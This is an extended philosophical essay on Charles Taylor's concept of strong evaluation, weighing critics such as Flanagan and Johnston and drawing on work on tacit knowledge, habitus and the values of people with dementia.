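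Taylor could also dispute the list of celebrities. In a note to the 1985 essay, he wrote that people can evaluate strongly in aesthetic as well as moral terms. Gauguin gave up a career in finance to paint, and he may well have thought that painting had a claim on him whether or not he felt like doing it. DeSouza goes further and says that explaining why one prefers Bach to Liszt involves a strong evaluation. This is true if the person thinks Bach's music is greater, but not if they just find it soothing.

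Whether the peasants count against Taylor depends partly on what an identity is. In *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*, Laitinen distinguishes practical identity from self-definition, which Taylor often conflated. A person's practical identity is his orientation in life, and Laitinen takes it to consist entirely of strong evaluations. His self-definition is broader, because it includes whatever he identifies with among his inborn traits, habits, achievements and reputation. If Taylor meant practical identity, his claim is close to true by definition, and Flanagan could not refute it by finding people with a firm sense of who they are. The claim about self-definition is more interesting but easier to doubt, since a man might think of himself as a fast runner and as Anna's brother without ranking anything as worthy.

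Laitinen answers that people need values to decide which of their features matter. Someone who values courage may accept his aggressive impulses as part of himself, while someone else may disown them. Most people probably do select features this way. But a weigher could select them by dwelling on the ones he enjoys thinking about. The result would still be a picture of himself, even if Taylor would find it shallow.

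Flanagan also argued that even ethically serious people evaluate weakly much of the time. They scratch when they itch, and they often plan their holidays just as a shrewd weak evaluator would. He concluded that there are no pure strong evaluators, and noted that Taylor did not believe in pure weak ones either. That would make it hard to draw a clear line between two types of person.

The political theorist Ruth Abbey replied in *Charles Taylor* (2000) that Taylor never meant every choice to involve strong evaluation. She is plainly right, since he used the choice between two pastries as an example of weak evaluation. The mixture that Flanagan described is what we would expect if everyone judges some things by their worth and others by how much they appeal. But a single judgement of worth in a lifetime could hardly give someone an identity. Taylor needs such judgements to govern at least some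 of what matters most to a person, and it is unclear how much would be enough to make someone a "strong evaluator".

Flanagan's most difficult challenge concerns the word "ethical". If the word covers only moral judgement in a narrow sense, many people with identities rarely judge their desires that way, and Taylor's claim about all persons is false. If it covers any assessment of desires as better or worse, someone convinced that her style, fashion or social class is superior is also a strong evaluator. Flanagan also thought observers would disagree about which assessments are ethical, because one that looks non-ethical from outside may be ethical to the person who makes it.

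Taylor's defenders accept that the snob is a strong evaluator. Meijer says that counting her as one is Taylor's point, provided she sees her standard as something people ought to live up to. This is less embarrassing than Flanagan supposed, because strong evaluations need not be admirable. Laitinen stresses that they can also be mistaken, since a thing's worth does not depend on anyone's response to it. The snob may be wrong that wearing cheap shoes is degrading, even if she sincerely thinks so.

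Counting the snob as a strong evaluator weakens Taylor's case against the weigher. He argued that someone who only weighed wants would lack the depth to be a friend or a confidant. The snob has depth in his technical sense, because she thinks about what kind of person her desires make her. Yet many people would rather confide in an easy-going weigher than in her. If the definition includes her, being a strong evaluator explains little about who would make a good friend.

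### Taylor's reply in 1994

Daniel Weinstock, a Canadian political philosopher, drew a political conclusion from a similar reading in "The Political Theory of Strong Evaluation" (1994). He argued that if being a full human agent involves examining one's deepest commitments, then a state that respects its citizens should protect their ability to do so, for example by leaving them free to revise those commitments and letting them learn about other ways of life. These are familiar liberal policies, and Taylor was a well-known critic of liberals who wanted the state to stay neutral about the good life. Weinstock was in effect arguing that Taylor's own theory of agency supported his opponents.

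Weinstock's essay appeared in a collection about Taylor's philosophy, and Taylor replied in the same book. He denied that people must have articulated and critically examined their framework (their background picture of what is worth more and less) before they can act from a strong evaluation, because that requirement would be too strict. They only have to operate with "a sense that some desires, goals, aspirations, are qualitatively higher than others".

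Taylor also regretted having used the word "evaluation" and said that he should find another term. He had already worried in 1985 that the word makes values sound like products of our own activity. Laitinen adds that it may suggest that valuing must be reflective. Nicholas Smith, in *Charles Taylor: Meaning, Morals and Modernity* (2002), avoids both problems by separating strong value from the act of evaluating. A strong value is a good that has a claim on someone, and a person can live by it without evaluating anything, as the farmer who says "you just don't" can be honest without ever ranking honesty above money.

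If a sense of the higher is enough, Flanagan's peasants are no longer counterexamples, and Weinstock's argument loses a premise. If citizens are persons without reflection, the state doesn't have to encourage it to make them persons. Someone who wants the state to encourage reflection would need a different argument, that examined commitments are better than unexamined ones. Taylor would have had some sympathy with that argument, since he thought people ought to re-examine what they value.

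Flanagan thought Taylor had changed his position, and Meijer quotes him as finding "significant modifications in the original picture" by the time of *Sources of the Self*. Abbey thinks Taylor only clarified what he had meant all along. There is good evidence for her view. The introduction to Taylor's 1985 papers already described people as understanding themselves against a background of distinctions of worth, and such a background can exist without anyone attending to it. His early papers also described people's deepest sense of what matters as largely inarticulate.

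But Taylor also wrote in the 1976 paper that the strong evaluator can articulate why his choice is superior, and he could not have kept this as a requirement after his reply. He had held two incompatible views and chose between them in 1994. Abbey is therefore right that the later view was present from the start, but Taylor did give something up, as Flanagan says, and Flanagan's criticism of the abandoned view was fair.

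The philosopher Annette Baier had reached a similar conclusion about conscience without discussing strong evaluation. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, quotes a 1985 essay in which Baier observed that people can reach verdicts of conscience without putting them into words. They can be certain that an act is wrong and find it hard to say why. Philosophy teachers make their students defend such intuitions by deriving them from a universal rule and treat those who can't as muddled, but Baier suspected that the teachers might be the ones who were muddled.

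Certainty without reasons is not always a sign of good judgement. Someone brought up to despise a neighbouring people may be just as certain and just as unable to explain why. That is a reason to distrust his conscience, but he still has one. He senses that some ways of living are higher than others, which is all that Taylor's reply requires.

### Contact with the good in *Sources of the Self*

Taylor had written in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that we would lose contact with the good without any articulation at all. If he meant that each person must do some articulating, his 1994 reply contradicts the book. On that reading, someone who only sensed, without words, that honesty is higher than profit would have no contact with honesty as a good, and it is hard to see what they would be sensing.

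Taylor's examples suggest that a good becomes available to a whole culture when some of its members express it. He wrote that the God of Abraham is there for people to believe in because others have told stories about him and prayed to him, and that universal human rights are there for people because others have proclaimed them, theorised about them and fought revolutions in their name. Most believers have never composed a prayer or written any theology. A person who never expressed a good himself would still be in contact with it if others in his culture had been expressing it for centuries.

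Taylor also thought that articulation helps individuals. He called certain goods moral sources because contemplating them gives people the strength to be good, and DeSouza mentions God and Plato's Forms as examples. Putting such a good into words can bring a person closer to it. On this view, the farmer might find it easier to resist a tempting offer if he sometimes thought or talked about honesty. That may be true of some people, but it concerns how firmly they hold a value they already have, so it does not conflict with the 1994 reply.

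The two statements are therefore consistent if "we" refers to a community and if articulation includes stories and rituals as well as explanations. But the second condition can weaken Taylor's warning. Scripter complains that Taylor relied heavily on the notion of articulation and left it "woefully under-articulated". If even a disgusted look at a man who sells a sick ewe counts as articulation, probably every human community has always had it, and Taylor was warning against something that never happens. His warning is stronger if only words count, but it then requires the further claim that people cannot pass on a value by example alone.

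Neither version gives any reason to doubt the farmer, who grew up among people who had words for fair dealing.

### What it means for a standard to be independent

The defenders agree that strong evaluation does not require eloquence, but they disagree about how much it does require. Much of their disagreement comes from the idea that a strong good is independent of what a person wants. This could mean that the good would be worth wanting even if he did not want it, or that he would be at fault for not wanting it. A week's rest by the sea is independent only in the first, weaker sense, because rest is good for people whatever they feel like, but nobody is to blame for preferring a week in the mountains.

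Laitinen uses the weaker sense to criticise Taylor's own example of the northern and southern holidays. Taylor treated the choice as a matter of mere preference, but Laitinen argues that exhilaration and relaxation are real goods that make either trip sensible. It would not be sensible to spend the fortnight wiggling one's toes in the mud of a nearby wasteland, even for someone who felt like it. Laitinen calls goods like exhilaration and relaxation "small values", a term he borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In this paper he distinguishes them from strong evaluations, which concern important values that a person is committed to and identifies with. He thinks the two differ only in degree, whereas preferences based purely on desire differ from both in kind.

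The philosopher David McPherson reads Laitinen's 2008 book as counting even small qualitative preferences as strong evaluations. This view avoids an arbitrary cut-off. If a love of justice and a liking for sea air both respond to something worth having, it is hard to say how important a preference must be to count as a strong evaluation. But the view also makes most of Taylor's weak evaluations strong, including the choice of a holiday, which Taylor had used to explain the difference.

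McPherson requires a strong good to have both of Taylor's marks. It must bind a person regardless of what he wants, and he must not trade it against mere wants. The holiday fails both tests. This requirement is closer to Taylor's examples of courage and cowardice, but people sometimes trade goods they take seriously. A woman may believe that she ought to keep up her music, feel ashamed of neglecting it, and still weigh it against an extra shift at work. She seems to evaluate her music strongly by the first mark but not by the second.

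### The farmer, the snob and a man who lives by comfort

Three characters show how much depends on these choices. Suppose the farmer would refuse any price for the sick ewe and would be ashamed if he became willing to sell. The snob thinks dressing badly is beneath her and can explain at length why. She would not say that she merely likes good tailoring. If she stopped caring how she dressed, she would think she had let herself go.

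The third is a man who lives by comfort alone. He works enough to pay for a warm flat and good food. He visits his sister because he enjoys her company, and he keeps his promises because arguments tire him. When asked about his way of life, he says it suits him and can describe in detail what he likes about it. He doesn't think his life is better than a more strenuous one, and if his tastes changed, he would change his life without regret.

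| What strong evaluation requires | Farmer | Snob | Man who lives by comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective judgement on narrowly ethical grounds | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| An explanation in words of worth | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| A sense that some goals are higher | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| A good that binds him or her and is not for trading | Strong | Depends on whether she would dress badly for money | Weak |
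| A response to any quality worth wanting | Strong | Strong | Strong |

All three are weak evaluators on the narrowest reading of strong evaluation and none is on the broadest, so counting weak evaluators is pointless unless the reading is specified. Flanagan required reflective ethical judgement for strong evaluation, so he could find weak evaluators everywhere. Taylor required much less and could find none.

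The reading in Taylor's 1994 reply classifies these people best. It separates the farmer from the man who lives by comfort, as the distinction was meant to do, without making fluency the test. Requiring words of worth would make the snob a strong evaluator and the farmer a weak one because the snob talks better. The broadest reading makes everyone a strong evaluator because it treats a liking for warm rooms and a refusal to cheat as the same kind of thing. Meeting McPherson's extra condition is useful evidence in doubtful cases, but requiring it would exclude some people who compromise on a standard they sincerely hold.

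### Whether there are any thorough weak evaluators

Meijer argues that Taylor meant the weigher as a purely hypothetical figure, not a psychological profile, to show what human agency would be like without strong evaluation. He therefore thinks that it is a mistake to look for real people like the man who lives by comfort, and that Flanagan wrongly turned an account of agency into a division between types of people.

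This is a fair description of how Taylor used the figure, but his claim is still open to counterexamples. If strong evaluation is essential to normal human agency, one normal adult who never does it would refute him. Taylor seems to have accepted this. DeSouza quotes him as saying that a person who only weighed, in all contexts of life, would be "a severely pathological case" and incapable of shame. That is a psychological prediction about such people, even if Taylor expected to find very few of them.

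The word "pathological" could make the claim impossible to refute if anyone who did not evaluate strongly counted as abnormal for that reason alone. The remark about shame is more useful because one can check it separately. Suppose the man who lives by comfort lets his sister down. If he is purely a weigher, he may dislike the quarrel that follows, but he will have nothing to feel bad about once she has forgiven him or if she never finds out. If he lies awake over it anyway, he probably has a standard that "it suits me" does not express.

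DeSouza describes strong evaluation as partly sensitivity to the norms and values of one's community. That is too broad, because a man who follows the rules only to avoid gossip is also sensitive to norms. If he broke one, he would dread being found out but might not feel ashamed of what he had done. Dread and shame can be hard for other people to tell apart, and sometimes for the person who feels them.

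Meijer also objects that Flanagan treats strong evaluation as optional when he writes of people who do not "go in for" it. Meijer points out that people get their ideas of worth from a tradition, and he quotes another commentator, Mark Redhead, who says that nobody can choose to be an atheist one day and a Catholic the next. This shows that people cannot drop their strong evaluations at will, but not that everyone has some.

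Laitinen makes a more modest claim, that persons are "actual or potential strong evaluators". This covers young children, and perhaps the man who lives by comfort, since he might one day find someone or something he thinks worth giving up comfort for. But it gives up the claim that everyone already has strong evaluations. Taylor's argument for that stronger claim works for most people, because shame, admiration and contempt are so common and normally involve a judgement of worth, but it does not rule out a few exceptions.

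### Values or only preferences

A thorough weak evaluator, if one existed, might still have values of some kind. The best argument for this is in the philosopher Paul Johnston's *The Contradictions of Modern Moral Philosophy* (1999). Johnston considered someone whose goal is to become famous. She can judge her other desires by whether they help or hinder that goal, yet she may regard the goal itself as just an expression of dispositions she happened to acquire. She can have preferences, form intentions and make choices without believing in ethics at all.

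She may also pursue fame for decades and lose sleep, money and friends over it. Most English speakers would say that she values fame, just as they would say that the man who lives by comfort values his quiet evenings. Philosophers who explain valuing as a form of caring could agree, if fame engages enough of her emotions and attention. There is also something objectionable about telling people that they don't value what they have spent their lives on, and doing so could become an excuse for ignoring what they want.

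Johnston concluded that strong evaluation is avoidable, and that anyone who denies that there are correct judgements about human action is committed to avoiding it. Meijer replies that Johnston took a subjectivist view of evaluation for granted, and that the popularity of such views does not show that anyone lives without strong evaluation. Meijer is right about the people who hold subjectivist views. A philosopher who thinks all evaluations are on a par may still feel, after lying to a friend, that he has done worse than frustrate one of his own preferences. If so, he is a strong evaluator despite his theory. *Human agents as strong evaluators* also defends Taylor against Flanagan's and Johnston's counterexamples. But Johnston's seeker of fame need not be like that philosopher, and Meijer's reply does not show that she is impossible.

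The argument that the seeker of fame has only preferences starts from the possibility of error. Laitinen writes that weak evaluations cannot be mistaken, because wanting something is enough to make it weakly valued. The seeker of fame can be wrong about how to become famous, or about whether she will enjoy it, but she cannot otherwise be wrong that fame is worth her trouble. If she stops wanting it, she has not failed at anything or let anything down. She also has nothing to argue about with someone who prefers obscurity, since each of them is only reporting a preference. A person who values honesty can be wrong about its worth, can fail by ceasing to care about it, and can argue with someone who doesn't value it. He can also be glad that someone corrected him.

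In a 2002 interview, Taylor asked whether anyone would want to lose their concern for people being tortured. Meijer thinks Johnston should have faced this question. It is a good one, but most people's answer doesn't prove that they evaluate strongly. A weigher who badly wants torture to stop also has a reason to refuse a drug that would make him indifferent, because he would then do less to stop it. He can refuse the drug without making any judgement of worth.

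To tell the two apart, one has to remove the consequences. Suppose he will spend the rest of his life alone on an island, unable to help or harm anyone, and the drug would spare him a good deal of distress. A thorough weigher then has no reason to refuse it unless he happens to want to stay as he is, but someone who thinks that not caring would make him a worse man, whatever he wanted, still has one. Many people would probably hesitate for that reason, which supports Taylor's view of most people but does not show that everyone would hesitate.

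A thoroughgoing weak evaluator is better described as having preferences but no values, if a value is something that a person can fall short of or be wrong about. Some of his preferences may be stable, and he may organise his life around them. We can call these values in a looser sense, as when people say that a man values his sleep, as long as this doesn't suggest that he also has a standard for judging what he wants. The stricter sense is better here because it preserves the difference between the farmer, who would be ashamed to stop minding about sick ewes, and the man who lives by comfort, who would find something else to enjoy.

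That man's preferences still matter. He can be hurt or disappointed like anyone else, and other people have good reason to consider what he wants. It would also be hard to identify him by asking. He says that his life suits him, but a modest nurse might say the same of hers and still be deeply ashamed if she began to neglect her patients.

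## Values held in habits and shared practices, 1990–2016

Taylor's 1994 reply required only a sense that some goals are higher than others. Someone who has that sense but no words for it must have it in some other form. In the 1990s Taylor and several other writers proposed that people can have it in the way they act, for example in how they bargain, how close they stand to someone, and how long they wait before answering.

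They were building on an older idea about skill. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the assumption that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult rules well or stupidly, for instance by picking an irrelevant one. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever start. So people must be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting a rule. Ryle's example was a witty man who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but cannot give anyone the recipe. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. He observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how.

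These arguments show that people can know things they cannot state, but a skill is not yet a value. A pickpocket, for example, may have a fine touch that he cannot explain. Ryle himself argued in a 1958 essay that knowing right from wrong is different from having a skill. A man may forget his Latin or lose his touch at tennis, but it would be absurd for him to say he had forgotten the difference between right and wrong, because losing that knowledge would partly mean ceasing to care. Anyone who claims that habits can hold values therefore has to explain what makes some habits more than skills.

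### The Dreyfus brothers on ethical skill

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, treated ethical conduct as a form of expertise, first in a 1990 essay on moral maturity. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), they divided the learning of a skill into five stages, which they illustrated with driving and chess.

A novice driver follows strict rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a certain speed, and stalls when the car is loaded and the road is steep. An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to follow a looser maxim, such as changing up when the motor sounds as if it is racing. At the third stage, competence, there is too much to notice, so the driver picks a goal and attends only to what bears on it. He decides deliberately whether to brake for a bend, and is relieved if he gets round it and shaken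 if he skids. After many such experiences he becomes proficient, and senses straight away that he is going too fast, though he still has to think about what to do. An expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without having to think about it.

The brothers tested how much an expert needs to think by having Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that arrived about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The test involved only one player, but it suggests he did not need conscious analysis to play well.

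They thought that ethical learning would follow the same course, and gave a deliberately oversimplified example. A child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where his friend is hiding. The friend dies, and the child feels guilt and regret and adopts the maxim that one may lie when the truth would get someone seriously hurt. That maxim also fails sometimes. With enough experience, he tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any maxim. He needs the regret in order to learn, just as a driver must dislike skidding to learn to drive properly.

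On this view, an expert may do badly in an interview because he is an expert. The brothers discussed women whom the American psychologist Carol Gilligan had interviewed, partly about Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug. When asked for the principles behind their conduct, the intuitive women gave banal answers, such as that they tried to make the world a better place. The brothers thought that Gilligan should not have asked for principles, which belong to the early stages of learning, but should have found out how often these women ran into moral problems and how they handled them. That is good advice, but a banal answer is not itself a sign of expertise, because people who have never thought about a subject and have no feel for it give them too.

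The comparison with driving is weakest on what counts as success. A driver who takes a bend too fast ends up off the road, whatever his instructor thinks. In ethics, the brothers said, an expert performance is one that recognised ethical experts would give and approve of. They admitted that this is circular but denied that the circle is vicious. But in a community that had always cheated outsiders and admired whoever did it best, the most practised cheat would seem to count as an ethical expert. *Dreyfus on expertise* makes a related objection, that the model assumes experts lose their prejudices and ideologies during training. The five stages would not remove a prejudice that everyone around the learner shared, because he would never regret acting on it.

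Another objection is that an expert who relies only on seeing what to do will be stuck when a case is new and he sees nothing, or when someone else sees the opposite. The brothers accepted part of this. A chess master has to analyse a position that could never arise in a normal game, just as anyone else would. They wrote that an ethical expert deciding who gets a place in a lifeboat may likewise have to fall back on principles, and will probably apply them crudely.

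They described a way to deliberate about difficult but familiar cases without using principles. The expert reviews how he came to see the situation as he does and pays attention to details he had passed over. If another expert disagrees, each tells the story of how he reached his view and tries to see things the other's way. The two may never agree, but they should at least be able to understand each other's decisions.

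This answers the claim that experts need principles, but it leaves open whether they need words. Explaining how one came to see a situation takes at least as much language as stating a rule. The farmer who says "you just don't" might judge every ordinary sale correctly and still be unable to take part in such a conversation. He would then have no way to persuade a neighbour and fewer ways to discover his own mistakes.

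People who act without principles can still act for reasons. Van Grunsven agrees with Hubert Dreyfus that rules detached from situations cannot capture this kind of know-how, but criticises him for concluding that the expert acts without concepts, reasons or self-awareness. The farmer's case supports the criticism. His reason for refusing may be that this ewe is sick and this man has not noticed, and he can have that reason without any general principle about trade.

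### Respect for elders without the word "deference"

Some habits, such as how close to stand to a grandfather, can only be learned from other people. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word "habitus" for the lasting dispositions that people acquire by growing up in a particular place in society, which shape how they move, speak, judge and choose. He developed the idea in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1977), drawing on his fieldwork among the Kabyle people of Algeria.

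Bourdieu's analysis of gifts shows why he thought a list of rules would miss something. A rule might require a man to give something in return for a gift, but he insults the giver if he does so immediately or gives back the same thing. He has to wait, though not so long that he seems ungrateful, and no rule specifies how long. *Pierre Bourdieu* compares this to telling a joke and to sport, where a good basketball player knows when to shoot as well as how.

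In *A concise genealogy and anatomy of habitus*, Wacquant (2016) argues that practice constantly revises a person's habitus, which can contain tensions and fit badly with the person's surroundings. He is replying to critics, who have often taken habitus to be a fixed programme that society installs in people. Bourdieu had developed the concept while studying people whose world was changing abruptly, in wartime Algeria and in the modernising French countryside. If Wacquant is right, we should not expect someone's habits to reveal a single consistent set of values any more than their survey answers would.

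Taylor used Bourdieu's idea in "To Follow a Rule" (1993). His main example was respect for elders. A boy learns to stand a little back from an old man, lower his voice, let the man speak first and pause before replying. His parents tell him to stand up straight and not to interrupt, but may never explain why. Taylor pointed out that someone who defers like this may not have the word "deference" in his vocabulary.

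The boy can still get it wrong. If he answers too quickly he is insolent, and if he bows too low he seems to be making fun of the old man. These are mistakes whatever he felt like doing, so the practice already has a standard that does not depend on what he wants. The standard also ranks things by worth, since his posture marks the old man as someone the young owe respect. Both parts of Taylor's idea of a strong good can be present in a practice before anyone has put them into words.

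Taylor went further and argued that practical understanding is more basic than explicit statements. People rely on it all the time but only sometimes put anything into words, and what they say makes sense only against that background. He compared explicit statements to islands in a sea. In 1976 he had introduced the strong evaluator as someone who could explain his choices, but now he was describing people whose explanations, if they had any, depended on an understanding they had never stated.

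Taylor thought that this grasp was more than conditioning. The essay starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's puzzle about how anyone knows what a rule requires when any explanation of it can be misread. A stranger might, for example, follow an arrow on a signpost towards its feathers instead of its point. Some philosophers conclude that we read arrows correctly only because we happened to be trained to react that way. Taylor replied that most of us have never thought about which way arrows point, but we have an understanding that we can draw on to correct the stranger.

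That suggests a way to distinguish a value from a drilled reaction without asking for a general explanation. Suppose the farmer tells his son not to sell sick ewes to the neighbours, and the son hides a ram's limp and sells it to a neighbour's widow. If the farmer is angry and says "not that either", his understanding of such sales goes beyond the instruction he gave. If he is puzzled or indifferent, he may only have learned a rule about ewes.

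### Four places to look for a value

If people can hold values in practices as well as in statements, the two may conflict. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa maps these conflicts in *Cuatro niveles de auto-interpretación* (2020), the Spanish version of an article that appeared in English in 2004. His framework, which takes most of its elements from Taylor, distinguishes four levels at which a society's understanding of itself can be found: its official ideas and doctrines, its institutions and practices, the explicit beliefs of individuals, and their feelings and bodily habits. The first and third levels are explicit, and the other two are implicit.

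Rosa argues that each level influences the others but none determines the rest. The same institution is compatible with several theories about it, and people can put the same theory into practice in several ways. He takes one example of a bodily habit from the American philosopher Iris Marion Young's essay "Throwing Like a Girl". The way a girl throws a ball can express a sense of herself and her place in the world, though a five-year-old probably has no idea that girls and boys throw differently. Rosa also imagines a man who sees himself as heterosexual and wants to be a good family man, but whose feelings and bodily life are homosexual. His explicit beliefs conflict with his implicit sense of himself, and he probably suffers as a result.

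A questionnaire that asked this man about his ideals would record only one side of the conflict. Rosa similarly criticises utilitarians who measure welfare by people's preferences for usually ignoring conflicts between what people explicitly want and what their habits and feelings express. But he does not assume that the implicit side is the true one, since people sometimes revise their beliefs about themselves to fit their feelings and sometimes work on their habits until they fit their ideals. A habit is therefore not automatically better evidence of what someone values than a statement is, and a smoker who says that he hates smoking may be right about his values.

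Taylor returned to the subject of meaning in practice in *The Language Animal* (2016). Keding and Bohmann (2017), in *Introduction to the Book Symposium on The Language Animal by Charles Taylor*, explain that he opposed theories on which language only labels things that exist without it. He thought expression also helps make human relationships and values what they are. One of his examples is an "avuncular" relationship, in which one man gives advice and a younger man accepts it. They need not announce this arrangement, because they set it up by the way they talk to each other. They could end it the same way, if the younger man began giving advice in return.

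Taylor called such practices enactments. People who treat each other as equals, or as adviser and advised, enact a value that forms part of their relationship. To understand that value, an outsider has to understand the whole pattern of talk and conduct around it. To learn what equality means in a village, for example, he would need to know not only the dictionary definition but also who interrupts whom and who may refuse a request without giving an excuse.

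Words still matter in the book. Taylor wrote that finding the right word brings something properly into view for the first time, and that in such cases "discovery and invention are two sides of the same coin". If finding the right word is partly invention, then what it describes was less definite before. The farmer may have been enacting something for years that was not yet clearly either honesty or loyalty to neighbours. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a person's values from what they do.

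### Honesty, fear of gossip and routine

The boy's respectful posture fits many values. In *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, a set of teaching notes on Taylor's essay, Rothfork observes that someone might behave deferentially out of commitment to a Confucian, aristocratic or Catholic order, or on the utilitarian ground that the uneducated should not judge what they know nothing about. The boy may also have no such commitment and only want to avoid a slap.

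The farmer's clean record has the same problem. He may be honest, he may fear gossip, or he may keep every sick ewe in the back pen until she recovers, as his father did, and never consider selling her. All three explanations predict the sales he has made, so another twenty years of similar sales would not help decide between them.

Other situations would help:

| Situation | If he is honest | If he fears for his reputation | If it is mere routine |
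|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour who has not noticed the illness offers to buy the ewe | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same offer comes from a stranger who knows nobody in the district | Refuses | Sells | Refuses |
| A neighbour knows about the illness and wants her anyway | Sells | Sells | Refuses |
| He is selling a tractor with a hidden crack in the gearbox | Mentions the crack | Mentions it if word might get round | Says nothing unless asked |
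| He learns that he sold a sick ewe by mistake, and the buyer blames bad hay | Owns up | Keeps quiet | Does nothing |

If the farmer acts in character, these two cases are enough to tell the three explanations apart. The case of the stranger distinguishes fear of gossip from honesty and routine, and the case of the neighbour who knows about the illness distinguishes routine from the other two. The second case also shows that an honest man would not always refuse to sell. Once the buyer knows everything, honesty gives the farmer no reason to keep the ewe, and if he still refuses, he is following a habit or has some other concern, such as pity for the animal.

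The Dreyfus brothers wrote that we can tell whether someone is courageous only by seeing how he responds in many different situations. But the number of situations matters less than whether rival explanations of his behaviour would lead us to expect different responses in them. Ordinary life has few such situations. In a small valley where people talk about one another, for example, honesty is usually in a person's interest, so honest and merely prudent people behave alike for years.

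Three explanations are also too few. A farmer who believes that God watches every sale and punishes cheats would act like the honest man in all five situations. A farmer who is loyal to his neighbours and thinks strangers can look after themselves would own up about the ewe and sell to the stranger. Many people have several of these motives at once. Each new explanation needs a new test, and some tests are impossible, since nobody can take away a man's faith to see whether he still deals honestly. Philosophers who understand valuing as caring would also look at his feelings.

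The same is true of people who say more. If a more fluent farmer declares that he could never deceive a buyer, his declaration is also an act with several possible explanations. He may say it because he fears gossip, for example. But speech has an advantage as evidence because people can talk about cases that have never happened. The fluent farmer can say what he would do about the stranger and the tractor, and his listener can compare this with what he does if a stranger ever comes. To learn as much about the inarticulate farmer, someone has to wait for the stranger, or at least describe him and ask for a yes or no.

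If someone asks the farmer about strangers, he may make up his mind on the spot instead of reporting a view he already held. His value can still be real, because his standard can be definite about neighbours, just as a law can be clear about cars and unclear about electric scooters.

### Whether the value is the farmer's or the valley's

The three explanations concern the farmer's own motives, but the writers who located values in practices were often describing groups. Taylor held that the ideas behind an institution can exist in the institution itself, even if nobody has spelled them out. In a passage that Rosa quotes, he gives the example of voting, where marking a piece of paper counts as taking part in a collective decision only because people share an understanding of what voting is. A man who goes to the polling station because his wife insists still casts a vote, even if he doesn't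 care about the idea behind the practice, which is that citizens should decide together how they are governed.

An act can therefore express a value that the person performing it does not hold. The boy who stands back to avoid a slap makes a gesture of respect, and everyone is right to see it as one, but he may not respect the old man. Observers who inferred his values from the practice alone would credit him with a value that only his community holds.

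"To Follow a Rule" could encourage that mistake, because some of its examples are activities that nobody can do alone. Two people working a two-handed saw share a rhythm, and Taylor argued that each of them acts as part of a "we", as people do in dancing and conversation. But while a man cannot keep using the saw properly after his partner lets go, he can keep telling the truth to someone who lies to him. A person may need a community to learn honest dealing, but can practise it without the community's cooperation.

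People who share a practice may not share the habits behind it. Turner (2013), in *Understanding the Tacit*, contrasts theories that treat habitus or a form of life as collective with an account on which each person has his own habits and adjusts them to public activities, rituals and performances. On the individual account, one farmer may have learned not to sell sick animals from a strict father, another from a sermon, and another by losing a friend over a bad horse. They all act the same way on market day and correct themselves when the others frown, and this requires nothing to pass between them except what everyone can see.

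This account better explains why people who have always behaved alike behave differently when circumstances change. It explains less well why members of a group can often predict what the others will find shameful in a case new to all of them. Some of that agreement must come from shared talk and stories as well as similar habits.

Rosa's examples of social change suggest that either a group's practices or its members' values can change without the other. East Germans acquired new institutions and official doctrines almost overnight at unification, while their old convictions and habits presumably lasted for some time. If their values had existed only in the old institutions, those values would have disappeared too. Rosa also follows Taylor in describing alienation, in which people continue a public practice without holding its values, because its norms have come to seem irrelevant or even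 monstrous to them.

A value in a practice therefore belongs to a participant only if he would still follow it, or at least judge himself by it, once the practice no longer required him to. The farmer might retire to a town where everyone expects buyers to look after themselves. If he sells his car there, points out the rust, and thinks less of people who hide it, the valley's standard has become his own. If he adopts the town's ways within a month and without discomfort, he was probably only following custom. His first few months there would be the most informative. Taylor thought that people depend on others to sustain their sense of what matters, so if the farmer began hiding rust after ten years in the town, he might have lost a value that had once been his.

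## Caring and acting for reasons one cannot state, 1999–2018

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999) that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still have values, and that their carers should act on those values. Someone with the disease can lose her memory of recent events, her ability to plan and many of her words. She may seem to have only passing wants if she can no longer explain what matters to her or arrange her life around it.

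Other philosophers argued that healthy people, too, can value things and act for good reasons without being able to say why. They all had to explain what makes something a person's value, if not the ability to state it. Some pointed to emotion, some to sensitivity to reasons, and some to direct experience of the thing valued. Inarticulate evaluators can have values on most of these accounts, but on several, so can people who only weigh their wants.

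### Values in people with dementia

In *Marginal Agents*, Packard (2023) recounts one of Jaworska's cases, that of Mrs. Rogoff, an excellent cook who took great pride in her cooking and developed dementia in her early eighties. Whenever her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking, Mrs. Rogoff became upset, so Fran found small kitchen tasks for her to do. Hunger cannot explain her distress, since Fran was making the meals. Mrs. Rogoff still thought of herself as a cook, and it hurt her to watch someone else do the job.

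Another case from the psychologist Steven Sabat's research was Dr. B., a retired academic who had great trouble finding words but could still tell worthwhile work from pastimes. He avoided the games at his day centre because he saw them as filler, but he treated his conversations with Sabat as a serious scientific project.

Jaworska used two signs to distinguish a value from a strong desire. Someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake or a real loss to stop caring about it, and she judges herself by how well she lives up to it. Neither is true of a passing wish for ice cream. The signs are close to Taylor's idea of a strong good, and a person can show both without any view of her life as a whole. Mrs. Rogoff's distress is good evidence that she judged herself as a cook, but weaker evidence that she would have thought it a mistake to stop caring about cooking, because someone who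 simply loved to cook might be just as upset.

A strong desire can also conflict with what a person values. Jaworska discussed someone with dementia who badly wants a new truck but does not realise that buying it would endanger the grandchildren's financial security. If this person values the grandchildren's security, the family can respect that value by arguing against buying the truck.

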